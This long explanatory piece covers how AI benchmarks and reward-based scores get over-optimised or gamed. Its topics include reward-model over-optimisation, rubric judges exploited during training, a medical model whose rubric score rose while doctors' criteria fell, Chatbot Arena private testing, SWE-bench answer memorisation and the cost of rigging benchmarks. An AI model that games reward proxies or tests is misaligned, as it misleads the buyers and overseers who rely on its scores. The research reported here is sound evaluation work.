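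A high correlation between goal and measure does not ensure that selecting only the top scorers will help. For errors with thick tails, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that selecting a smaller share of systems than about $\sqrt{1/\rho^2-1}$ may be counterproductive, where $\rho$ is the correlation among all systems. With a correlation of 0.99, that threshold is the top 14%, and lowering it to the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. If the goal and error both follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.99 stays useful until the buyer is selecting roughly one system in 50 billion, and selecting an even smaller share does no harm.

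Thinner tails aren't always safer once the error depends on the goal. In the last row, the expected goal falls in proportion to $1/m^{b-1}$, where $m$ is the cut-off and a larger $b$ means a thinner tail. Doubling the cut-off divides the expected goal by 4 if $b$ is 3 and by 16 if $b$ is 5. In this model, a thinner tail means a large error is stronger evidence of a low goal.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a content recommender whose designers underestimated how much its past recommendations would shift a user's tastes. Across 100,000 versions, the designers' measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the user's real satisfaction. The version that scored best on this measure had a satisfaction score of 986, while the highest available was 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't treat this toy model as strong evidence about real recommenders. But since a buyer rarely knows how a score's errors behave,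 it is safer to use the score to draw up a shortlist than to pick the winner.

### The rise and fall of reward-model scores

The best-known measurements of over-optimisation come from reward models. Gao and colleagues wanted to know how far a developer can optimise against a reward model before people start to like the answers less. Asking people at every step would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels.

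They then optimised against the proxies in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, a language model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks one. In reinforcement learning, training adjusts the language model itself to raise the proxy's score. They measured how far the answers had moved from the original model's with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If $d$ is its square root, the gold score followed these curves:

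$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods. In both, the gold score rises and then falls, while the proxy's score keeps rising. For best-of-$n$, the gold score peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$, and the divergence is $\log n-(n-1)/n$. With invented values of $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$, the gold score peaks at 1 with about 150 sampled answers and falls to 0.66 with 60,000.

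Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula from data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted the results up to $n=60{,}000$. Larger proxies and more training data reduced over-optimisation. Larger language models gained less from optimisation, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same distance.

Luck alone can't explain these curves, because under the shrinkage formula a higher proxy score always means a higher expected gold score, even if the gain is smaller than it appears. The team attributes the fall in gold score mainly to the extremal variant. They didn't expect to see the adversarial variant, because their GPT-3-era models weren't capable enough to manipulate a proxy. The experiment also leaves out any difference between the gold model and what people want.

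They found no equally clean formula for the effect of the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, provide one. If a proxy learns from $M$ comparisons, it has information about at most $2M$ answers, and the best of $N$ draws from a bell curve is on average about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the mean. The possible gain $\Delta$ is therefore limited by both the data and the permitted divergence $K$:

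$$\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the answers' real quality and $p$ is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Optimising beyond $K\approx\log(pM)$ brings no further gain and risks over-optimisation. More data raises the limit on the gain very slowly. If $p$ is close to 1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises that limit by only about 40%.

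They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The square root of the logarithm accounted for 97–99% of the variation and fitted better than the alternatives they tried.

Optimising a flawed proxy doesn't always make real quality rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* notes that a proxy that is wrong by the same amount for every answer still ranks them perfectly. It also cites 2025 work by Khalaf and colleagues on selecting among finished answers, where real quality may rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. Still, the 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* reports over-optimisation under both training and selection. Retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows over-optimisation, but with diminishing returns.

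Recent work also measures the effect of optimising the score during training. Many developers now use a rubric, a list of criteria that a judge model checks and combines into a reward. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) has a second, stronger judge from another model family grade the same answers every 20 training steps, and tracks the share of criteria that only the training judge accepts. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the training judge with a panel of three leading models and gives credit only where all three agree. Both methods reveal answers that exploit a weak judge, but neither can detect a fault in how the reward combines the criteria, because the added judges use the same criteria and their results are combined in the same way.

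### Composites: effort goes where points are cheapest

Manheim and Garrabrant describe their variants of Goodhart's law for a single metric and say that several metrics behave similarly. With a composite, developers can also choose which of the weighted dimensions to improve. If dimension $k$ has weight $w_k$ and one more point on it costs $c_k$, the score rises most per unit of money spent where $w_k/c_k$ is largest, which may not be where the buyer needs improvement. This affects many benchmarks, since 61% of those that Bean and colleagues reviewed define what they measure as a combination of parts.

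Suppose a leaderboard ranks the hospital's candidates by the plain mean of their scores. B's developer makes the assistant faster by removing a step in which it checks its own answer. Its score for speed rises by 12 points, and its score for declining to guess falls by 4.

| Assistant B (invented) | Mean | A doctor reviews each answer | Nobody reviews the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 75 | 76 | 78 |
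| After | 77 | 78 | 77.6 |

B now leads the ranking outright. It has become better for a hospital whose doctors review the replies and slightly worse for one that sends them straight to patients. For the second hospital, a point for declining to guess is worth four points for speed, but the mean weights them equally. Any change that loses between a quarter of a point and a full point for declining to guess, for each point gained for speed, will raise the mean while making the assistant worse for unreviewed use.

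The problem is more serious if the composite omits something important. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied this for employees in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. One of their examples is paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests didn't measure.

Their model assumes that a worker divides attention between tasks, that how hard the worker finds the job depends only on the total attention given, and that the worker will do a certain amount without a bonus. In one case, one of the tasks is impossible to measure, but the job is worthless without it. Any bonus for the measured task, however small, then moves all the worker's attention to that task. With a fixed wage, the worker has no reason to prefer either task and will divide the time as the employer asks. The best bonus is therefore zero, even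 if the measured task is valuable and the measurement is perfect.

In less extreme cases, some bonus may be worthwhile. Ignoring the cost of risk to the worker, the best rate is

$$\text{rate}=B_1-k\,B_2$$

where $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the value of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks, and $k$ is how much unmeasured effort the worker gives up for each extra unit of measured effort. Suppose a leaderboard can't measure guessing, and each point of speed costs a third of a point of declining to guess, as it did for B. For unreviewed replies, the formula gives $0.1-0.4/3$, or about −0.03, so a leaderboard for that use should give speed no weight. For reviewed replies, it gives $0.2-0.1/3$, or about 0.17, so rewarding speed makes sense.

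The sign of $k$ matters most in this argument. If working on one task makes the other easier, $k$ is negative and the measured task should get a larger reward than its own value would justify. This may be true of many AI skills, since systems that do well on one test usually do well on others. It is less likely to be true of guessing, which varies widely between equally capable models.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a similar result for a machine that optimises a fixed objective. People value several attributes of the world, but the objective includes only some of them, and limited resources force trade-offs among them all. If the optimisation settles, every attribute missing from the objective will be at its minimum. Otherwise the machine could reduce a missing attribute further and use the freed resources to raise one that the objective includes.

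They illustrate the model with a recommender that has four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's well-being. The total value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Total value is highest, at 20, when each attribute is 5. If the objective includes only revenue and engagement, and no attribute can go below zero, optimising it raises those two to about 7.1 each and reduces diversity and well-being to zero. The objective rises from 10 to 14.1, while the total value falls from 20 to 14.1.

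They point out that a minimum isn't necessarily a disaster. To prove that optimisation must eventually do serious harm, they need two more conditions. Pushing any attribute far enough must lead to a state that is impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to become bad enough. They also show that an incomplete objective can be safe for small steps if it includes the attributes that currently matter most and the machine wastes no resources. The designer then has to revise the objective as conditions change.

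A medical experiment shows this kind of neglect in a real composite score. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to answer health questions, using a weighted sum of rubric criteria as the reward. It then scored the model on the same kind of rubric and on separate criteria, written by doctors, that were not used in training. The rubric score rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while the score on the doctors' criteria fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

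The trained model's answers were four times as long. It wrote more than 10,000 characters in response to "My baby has a fever" and met neither of the doctors' criteria for that case. In another answer, it wrote 2,165 characters before it first said to call an ambulance. Under a weighted sum, a reminder to drink water can add as much to the score as a correct judgement of urgency, and is much easier to produce.

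Cutting the answers by 42% left the score on the doctors' criteria unchanged, so length wasn't the main cause. The researchers then kept every criterion word for word but grouped them, giving credit for a group only if the answer met all its criteria. This recovered a third of the loss. Their full method, which also cancels a group's credit for specified failures, reached 36.8 on the doctors' criteria and 35.0 on the rubric. Both scores are higher than the weighted sum's, but the first is still well below the untrained model's 54.1.

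AI judges did all this scoring, so the experiment doesn't directly show what doctors would prefer. But when two judges compared the medical answers without a rubric, both favoured the untrained model, one in about two thirds of pairs and the other in nearly all. In writing and dialogue, however, both judges preferred the trained model.

The researchers could also see the bad incentive before any training. They made small edits to the untrained model's answers in 300 medical cases and recorded how the weighted sum changed. Rewording an answer without changing its meaning moved the sum by about one point, a rough measure of the noise. Naming a specific item without discussing it added 7.3 points. Recommending a needless, risky test added 0.3, and deleting the most important advice lowered the sum by only 0.9. Anyone who publishes a composite can run the same check by making the easiest changes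 a developer might try and comparing their effect on the score with their effect on the system's users.

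## Keep a published score hard to game

Developers have raised their scores on several well-known public rankings without making their models correspondingly better. In most cases the weakness was in the test or the rules for reporting results, so publishing separate scores instead of a single one wouldn't have fixed it.

### Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website where anyone can enter a prompt, compare replies from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model $i$ a strength $\pi_i$ and assumes that

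$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i+\pi_j}$$

The published score is a logarithm of this strength, scaled so that a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the time.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) combined data on 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. In contests collected between January and March 2025, the paper identified 27 private models that Meta was testing shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. A provider could test many versions at once, release the one with the highest score and keep the other scores secret.

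If the versions are equally good, the winner's advantage is luck. Against evenly matched opponents, a score from $n$ votes has a standard error of roughly $347/\sqrt{n}$ points, or 6.3 points after 3,000 votes. The best of 27 equal versions would score about 13 points too high on average, until new votes corrected the error.

Singh and colleagues suggested a much larger effect. In one place, their paper gives a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 versions, and in another, about 50 points from 20. LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the gain depends on how much the simulated versions vary, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It put the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The formula above gives 14 points for that case, so LMArena is probably right about the size of the gain from luck.

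But if voters really prefer some versions to others, the best one keeps its lead however many votes come in. LMArena considers this a benefit because the site helps providers find their best models. Submitting several versions is still unfair to a rival who submits only one. The winning version is also the one that the site's voters prefer, and a hospital's patients may want something different.

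Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of a model without telling the operators. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four models in between. LMArena replied that the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is within expected noise. That is correct, but a provider who could publish only the higher score would keep the 17-point advantage until new votes removed it. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

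Both sides had an interest in the outcome, since several of the researchers work at Cohere, which submits its own models to the site, and LMArena was defending its reputation. Singh and colleagues believe that only certain providers knew they could test many versions privately, while LMArena says its policy has been public since March 2024 and applies to everyone. The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed that LMArena's first replies didn't address the main point, that providers had a reason to submit dozens of models and publish only the best score.

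LMArena has since promised that if a provider tests more than 10 versions in parallel, it will label the released model's score "provisional" until the model collects 2,000 new votes. The new votes reduce the effect of luck on the score. Singh and colleagues want the site to publish every score, including those of private versions, and to limit how many versions a provider can test at once, perhaps to three. Readers could then see how many versions a provider tested to get a winning score.

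A provider that runs its own model for the site also receives every prompt the model answers. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 41 fully open-source models together received 9%. Old prompts help predict new ones because people repeat questions. In a sample that Cohere received, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 came up again word for word in January.

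To measure how much this data helps, the team trained a small model on three mixtures containing 0%, 30% and 70% Arena data. They tested each version on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, with an AI judge comparing its answers to those of Llama 3.1 8B. The win rate rose from 23.5% to 42.7% and then 49.9%. On MMLU's academic questions, the scores were 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, so the gain didn't carry over. LMArena objected that a fixed set of prompts with an AI judge isn't the Arena. ArenaHard's rankings correlate at 98.6% with the site's, but that correlation was measured on existing models and may not hold for one trained on the site's prompts.

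Both problems arose because providers could hide results and partly predict the questions, not because results were reduced to one number. A provider reporting several separate scores could still test 27 versions and publish only the most attractive set of scores.

### Practising the type of question

A developer can also gain an advantage by training on questions similar to a test's, without seeing any of the actual ones. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) define "training on the test task" as any use of knowledge about the tests during training, such as adding practice questions to the training data or choosing the data by its effect on benchmark scores. They don't consider this malpractice and think it may be unavoidable.

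They tested 56 models on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and fitted this formula to the accuracy $A$:

$$A=\alpha\max(0,\ \log C-c)+\theta N+r$$

$C$ is the amount of computing used to train the model, $c$ is the point at which models start to do better than guessing, and $r$ is the accuracy of guessing. $N$ is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is the advantage of newer models over older ones trained with the same amount of computing. $\theta$ was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

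The researchers then trained every model on the same practice examples, about 100,000 multiple-choice examples for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The newer models' advantage became small and statistically insignificant. As a check, they trained copies of the older models on these examples, and the copies outscored the originals by about as much as the newer models had. Training both groups removed this gap too.

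The fault here is also in the test, since the scores partly measure how familiar a model is with a type of question. Averaging several multiple-choice tests doesn't remove this effect, and neither does reporting them separately. Giving every model the same practice makes the comparison fairer, but the tester must be able to train the models, which is difficult when their developers keep them closed.

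### The end of SWE-bench Verified

In August 2024, OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks selected from 1,699 that software engineers had checked from an earlier benchmark. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and asked other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons.

First, many of the tasks reject correct answers. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 82 of the tasks (59.4%), so at least 16% of the whole benchmark is faulty. In one task, the tests require a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a good fix that uses another name fails. A model that failed all the faulty tasks could score at most about 84%, and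 the best published score had already reached 80.9%.

The second reason is that models had been trained on the answers, because developers use the public software projects behind the tasks as training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter that the description didn't mention, and the model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the software's release notes. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every task. Each of the three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks.

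The two faults make each other worse. If a test has a hidden requirement, a model that has memorized the original fix is more likely to pass than one that works out a good fix.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July. The best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents under human supervision judged 200 of the tasks broken, while a separate review by software engineers found 249. If the engineers are right, only 482 tasks are sound, so a model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least 105 broken ones. That doesn't prove the model had memorised them, because some broken tasks accept incomplete fixes.

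In both cases the pass rate was misleading before anyone combined it with other results. A composite can help, because its operator can replace a bad test and keep publishing the index. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' recorded histories.

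Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI published its findings but not its verdict on each task, so other people can't recalculate scores on the sound tasks alone. Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to publish its audit results, any requirements that the tests assume but don't state, its checks for leaked answers, and a second score on the cleaner tasks. Developers would have to help with the leak checks. Andy Zhang, Kevin Klyman and colleagues (2025) found in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* that most models have no public figures on how much of a test was in their training data, and outsiders can't measure this without the data.

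### How many tasks a developer must train on

The aggregation rule affects how much cheating it takes to reach first place. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (May 2026), Gordienko and colleagues calculate the smallest number of tasks a developer would have to train on to put a given model first.

For the arithmetic mean, suppose that the model trails the leader by $\Delta$ on a benchmark with $m$ tasks. Let $G_{(1)}$ be the largest gain that training on one task could bring, $G_{(2)}$ the next largest, and so on. The answer is the smallest $k$ for which

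$$G_{(1)}+G_{(2)}+\dots+G_{(k)}\ \ge\ m\,\Delta$$

A model whose average score on 24 tasks is 5 points behind another model's needs 120 more points in total to catch up. If it scores 40 on each of its two worst tasks, training that raises both to 100 is enough.

If models are ranked by median score, a developer only has to raise about half of its model's task scores to the level of the best rival's median. If they are ranked by pairwise majority, the model must do at least as well as each rival on half the tasks. The mean win rate ignores the size of a lead, so a few very large gains can't make up for mediocre results elsewhere.

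The team calculated the number for each of 22 models on MMLU and 4,507 models on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks. The table gives the number for the median model on each benchmark.

| Rule | MMLU (57 subjects) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Median | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Arithmetic mean | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |

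The developers most tempted to cheat probably have models much closer to the top than the median model. On MMLU, three of the 22 models could reach first place under the arithmetic mean by training on five subjects or fewer. Two could do so under the median, and under each of the other rules only the current leader, which needs no training, qualifies. On BIG-Bench Hard, about 1% of models could do the same under the mean or the median, 0.5% under the mean win rate and 0.3% under pairwise majority. For models near the top, then, pairwise majority is at least as hard to rig as the mean win rate.

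The calculation makes cheating look easier than it is, because it assumes that training on a task brings a perfect score and never lowers the model's scores on others, and that rivals don't respond. Gordienko and colleagues also prove that finding the set of tasks that takes the least effort to train on under the mean win rate is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. This gives little protection in practice, since they solved the problem for both benchmarks with standard software.

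The mean win rate is hard to game through training, but adding a model can reverse the order of models already in the ranking. HELM switched one of its leaderboards from win rates to mean scores in 2025 partly for this reason. On a leaderboard that accepts uploads from anyone, a developer could exploit this by adding weak models that beat a rival's model on tasks where they lose to the developer's own. An operator could keep win rates and prevent this by comparing every model with the same fixed set of reference models.

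These numbers are also a reason to use composites. A developer can game a ranking based on one test by training on that test, but to game even the arithmetic mean on MMLU, the median model's developer would have to train on 16 subjects. Training on more tasks costs more and is easier to detect. Composites offer less protection when their tests are similar. All 57 MMLU subjects use multiple-choice questions, so practice with that format can raise many of the scores at once. Tests that differ in format as well as subject should be harder to game together.

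### Private tasks drawn at random

Secret tasks are harder to train on, and secrecy may also persuade developers to work on things the evaluator hasn't thought of testing. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Strategic Evaluation*, analyse this as a game between an evaluator and a developer. Let $f(\theta)$ be how well model $\theta$ does on task $f$, and let $\mu(f)$ be that task's share of what matters to society. The evaluator wants the developer to build the model with the highest value of

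$$u(\theta)=\sum_f \mu(f)\,f(\theta)$$

but knows only some of the tasks. The evaluator announces how the test will work, the developer builds a model to score as well as possible, and then the evaluator tests it.

If the evaluator publishes a fixed set of tasks, the developer builds whichever model does best on them. A different model might do better on an important task missing from the set, but the developer has no reason to build it. Truong and colleagues prove that any published set could leave out such a task. The proof doesn't show how often this happens, and the harm is smaller when the untested skill improves along with the tested ones.

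Now suppose the evaluator draws one task at random from a private collection. The developer has to prepare for whatever might come up. A developer who thinks the test may include children's drug doses will work on them even if the evaluator has no such question. If $\tilde\pi$ is the developer's belief about how likely each task is, the loss compared with the best possible model is at most

$$4B\cdot\mathrm{TV}(\mu,\tilde\pi),\qquad \mathrm{TV}(\mu,\tilde\pi)=\tfrac12\sum_f|\mu(f)-\tilde\pi(f)|$$

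$B$ is the largest possible difference between two models on any one task. If children's doses are 20% of what matters but the developer expects them to be 15% of the test, and overestimates one other topic by the same 5 percentage points, TV is 0.05 and the loss is at most $0.2B$. Once TV reaches 0.25, the guarantee is useless because no loss can exceed $B$ anyway. The method therefore works best with a developer who knows what users need and believes the evaluator knows it too.

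A score from one task is far too noisy for a leaderboard. Drawing $k$ tasks divides the variance by about $k$, but it also reveals more. In the model, the developer sees the tasks after each round and learns which kinds the evaluator favours. After $t$ rounds, the upper limit on the loss is proportional to

$$\frac{kt}{kt+|F|}$$

where $|F|$ is the number of tasks that exist. With 400 tasks and 8 drawn per round, this fraction is one sixth after 10 rounds and two thirds after 100. Chatbot Arena shows how such a leak can occur without anyone publishing the tasks, since providers received the prompts when their models answered them.

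The evaluator can counteract the leak by finding and filling gaps in the test, for example with the help of users' failure reports. Truong and colleagues simulated this with tasks based on MMLU-Pro. The tasks drew on eight skills, but the evaluator had tests for only four. When the evaluator published fixed tasks, the resulting models fell well short of the best possible model, however many tasks it published. When it used random private tasks, a developer who knew about all eight skills and had enough practice tasks produced a model close to the best possible. Over repeated rounds, the losses kept growing if the evaluator never filled the gaps, but rose and then fell if it did.

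They also derive a formula for how many tasks to draw per round. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of scores across tasks and $\rho$ is the rate at which the evaluator corrects the test,

$$k^*=\frac{\sigma\rho|F|}{\sqrt{\rho|F|}-\sigma}$$

For 400 pass-or-fail questions with $\sigma=0.5$ and $\rho=0.1$, the formula recommends drawing three or four questions. The resulting score would have a standard error of about 27 points, too large to separate close contenders. The formula recommends so few questions because it weights a unit of variance the same as a unit of lost quality. An evaluator who needs a precise ranking should draw many more questions and replace them faster.

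Replacing test tasks takes work, and Truong and colleagues note that HELM added only about 20 benchmarks in five years. Private tasks are also harder for outsiders to audit, which matters because even a respected test can contain many faults, as reviews of SWE-bench found. An evaluator can reduce this problem by letting an independent reviewer see the current tasks and by publishing retired ones.

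### Secret weights

An evaluator can also publish the dimensions but keep the weights secret. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, trace this idea to Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study every subject if they couldn't tell which ones the examiners would test. By contrast, *U.S. News* published the weights for its ranking of American law schools. Some schools admitted fewer full-time students to raise their median test scores, and others created jobs for their own graduates to raise their employment figures.

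Ederer and colleagues extend Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of a worker with two tasks. The employer wants effort on both tasks but doesn't know which one the worker finds easier. If the employer announces fixed rates of pay for each task, at least one type of worker will neglect a task completely, even if workers can choose among several contracts.

Suppose instead that the employer promises to toss a coin after the work is done. One task will earn the high rate $a$ and the other the low rate $b$. If the worker's results are $x_1$ and $x_2$, the two possible payments differ by

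$$(a-b)(x_1-x_2)$$

A worker who dislikes risk can reduce it by making the two results more equal. Suppose a leaderboard will give one of two dimensions a weight of 0.8 and the other 0.2, without revealing which in advance. An assistant with 90 for accuracy and 50 for safety will get either 82 or 58, while one with 70 for both will get 70 either way. Both average 70, so a cautious developer would prefer the balanced assistant.

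The employer must pay a cautious worker more to accept the uncertainty. Secrecy is worse than openness if the employer already knows which task the worker finds easier, if the worker isn't cautious enough to work on both tasks, or if the employer has little need for balance between the tasks. Ederer and colleagues prove that secrecy is better in some other cases, such as when the worker only slightly prefers one task.

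AI developers may not be cautious enough for this to work. A developer who wants the highest expected score will act as if the evaluator had published the average weights. For a developer who wants to rank first, secret weights could even encourage the specialisation they were supposed to prevent. If the leading rival scores 75 on both dimensions, the assistant with 90 and 50 has an even chance of beating it, while the balanced assistant with 70 and 70 has no chance.

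Secret weights also require trust that the evaluator didn't choose them after seeing the scores. In Ederer and colleagues' scheme, the employer commits to the coin toss before the work begins. A leaderboard could similarly give its weights to an independent party before testing starts. If buyers each apply their own weights, developers face some of the same uncertainty without anyone having to keep a secret.

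## Report the full results and postpone the weighting

In deferred aggregation, the evaluator publishes the separate scores, the result on every test item, the uncertainty and the test conditions. The buyer then sets the weights and minimum scores, and computes a combined score when there is a decision to make.

The hospital, as the buyer, also has to collect some evidence, because only it can sample the questions its patients send, watch how its doctors correct drafts, and record whether a mistake reaches a patient. The developer is the only one who can say exactly which version it tested and warn customers when that version changes. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* recommends dividing responsibility this way because nobody sees the whole path from a benchmark to its consequences.

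### The case for publishing more

Burnell and colleagues object to AI researchers' habit of reporting only aggregate figures and keeping the underlying results private. They cite a 2018 analysis in which only 4% of papers at leading AI venues fully reported their evaluation results.

Some of their examples are failures that nobody could have found from a total score. One AI system screened for breast cancer better overall than six radiologists, but it missed several cancers that all six found. An image classifier that seemed excellent at recognising ships and horses was relying on backgrounds and watermarks. Totals also depend on weightings that few people would defend. The leaderboard for BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks, gave a test of sports understanding the same weight as a test of causal reasoning.

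They make four recommendations:

- Break results down by whatever is likely to affect performance, and explain any aggregation.
- Design benchmarks that vary those features systematically, and label each item with them.
- Publish every recorded result for each system on each item, including response times and the steps it took.
- Publish enough about each item for other people to run their own analyses.

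Breaking down results takes work because someone has to label the items. Small subsets also produce false alarms. If an evaluator makes 20 independent comparisons between groups that don't really differ, using the usual 5% significance threshold, the chance of finding at least one apparent difference is 64%. Burnell and colleagues recommend using large and varied test sets, correcting for the number of comparisons, and naming the important features in advance where possible. They also accept that the effort should depend on how much harm a failure could do.

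Researchers get little credit for cleaning and documenting their full results, and some fear that sharing them will let others find flaws in their systems or publish a discovery first. Burnell and colleagues therefore want journals and funders to require researchers to share the data, and want each set of results to have a citable identifier.

### What to keep

Different later uses need different records:

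| What a later user may want to do | What the evaluator has to keep |
|---|---|
| Change the weights on the dimensions | Scores on their original scales |
| Match the mix of cases to their own | The result on each item, with labels for the kind of case |
| Count replies that are both accurate and safe | Both scores for the same reply |
| Compare two systems precisely | Both systems' results on the same items |
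| Separate fixed failures from random ones | Every repeated run, kept separate |
| Check the grading | The replies, the grading instructions and the grader's decisions |

The profile is enough for only the first of these uses. For example, a hospital needs the individual replies to work out what share are both accurate and safe.

Separate error margins aren't enough either. The variance of a weighted mean is

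$$\mathrm{Var}(S)=\sum_j\sum_k w_j\,w_k\,\mathrm{Cov}(q_j,q_k)$$

so it depends on whether errors on different dimensions go together. Suppose two equally weighted dimensions each have a standard error of 2 points. Their mean has a standard error of 1.4 points if the errors are independent, but 2 points if they rise and fall together. That can happen when both scores come from the same replies. With the item results, a user can estimate the error for any weights by drawing many random samples of items, with replacement, and recomputing the score each time.

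*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) points out that every benchmark run already produces item-level data, which evaluators routinely discard after computing the totals. To show that keeping the data is feasible, the paper presents OpenEval, an archive of 10.7 million responses from 444 models to more than 160,000 items. OpenEval stores the original item separately from the exact input the model received, because evaluators often reword a question or add instructions.

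Test conditions can matter as much as the model. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) cites LLaMA 65B, which scored 63.7 on MMLU with one piece of testing software and 48.8 with another. The paper proposes a common format that records who ran the test, which model they used and how they accessed it, the settings, and what the score means, including whether higher is better. A score of 0.31 might be good for toxicity but poor for coding. The record omits unknown settings instead of filling in defaults, and the archive keeps both scores when two sources report different ones.

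By May 2026 the archive held more than 200,000 aggregate results, in 31 original formats. The item-level file is optional because requiring it would have excluded most already published results. A buyer can therefore use the archive to find conflicting scores, but often can't tell which items caused them to differ.

The framework that Raza and colleagues published in September 2026 shows why the original scores are worth keeping alongside any simplified version. For most rates where higher is better, its 0-to-4 scale gives a 3 to results from 60% to just under 80%, and a 4 to results of 80% or more. Systems at 61% and 79% therefore get the same grade, while systems at 79% and 81% differ by a full grade. In head-to-head comparisons, a system's grade also depends on which other systems are in the pool. To address these problems, Raza and colleagues attach an evidence package to each profile,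 with the original scores, confidence intervals, model settings, checks for leaked test data, and the version of the comparison pool.

### Private and sensitive data

Evaluators can't always publish everything. Patients' questions contain personal details, a developer may consider its model's outputs trade secrets, and published test questions soon end up in training data. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* therefore demands release only where it is legally and ethically feasible.

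*When benchmark inferences do not compose* proposes a more useful standard, which is whether someone can check the particular claim a later user wants to make. An independent auditor might inspect the data, or outsiders might run their analyses in a secure environment without taking any data out. A detailed table of derived results is sometimes enough, but a total score isn't if it would be the same whether or not the claim was true.

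For the hospital, such a table could have one row per question, listing the type of question, the assistant's score on each dimension, and an arbitrary number in place of the patient's name. Other hospitals could apply their own weights and mix of questions, but because the text would stay inside the hospital, they would need an auditor's help to check the grading. Rare combinations of labels might still identify a patient, so the hospital should merge small categories before it releases the table.

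Pass-or-fail marks alone are a poor substitute for full results, even when they cover every item, because they don't show why a model failed. A model may fail a safety test because it lacks the ability, the policy is ambiguous, its instructions conflict or the grader is inconsistent, and a buyer would respond differently to each.

### Results for different groups of people

Disaggregated evaluation means reporting results separately for different groups of people. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas et al., 2021) describes the choices this involves. An evaluator has to decide, for example, whether to explore the data for gaps or to confirm a gap that someone already suspects. Exploration can reveal possible gaps, but confirming them takes new data.

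Evaluators also have to choose whether to examine combinations, such as older women, as well as age and sex separately. Combinations can reveal failures that neither breakdown shows, but the groups shrink quickly. Five age bands, two sexes and four ethnic groups make 40 combinations. If 1,000 questions are spread evenly, each combination has 25. An accuracy of 80% then has a standard error of 8 percentage points in each group, compared with 1.3 overall. Without the standard errors, a reader would probably mistake some chance differences for discrimination and might trust a reassuring result based on far too few cases.

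People whose photographs or records are collected may not have agreed to their use for this purpose. Publishing the dataset lets others check the results, but also lets them use the data in ways those people would object to.

Practitioners find these choices hard. *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* reports on interviews and workshops with 33 practitioners from ten teams at three technology companies. They had trouble even choosing which performance measures to compare.

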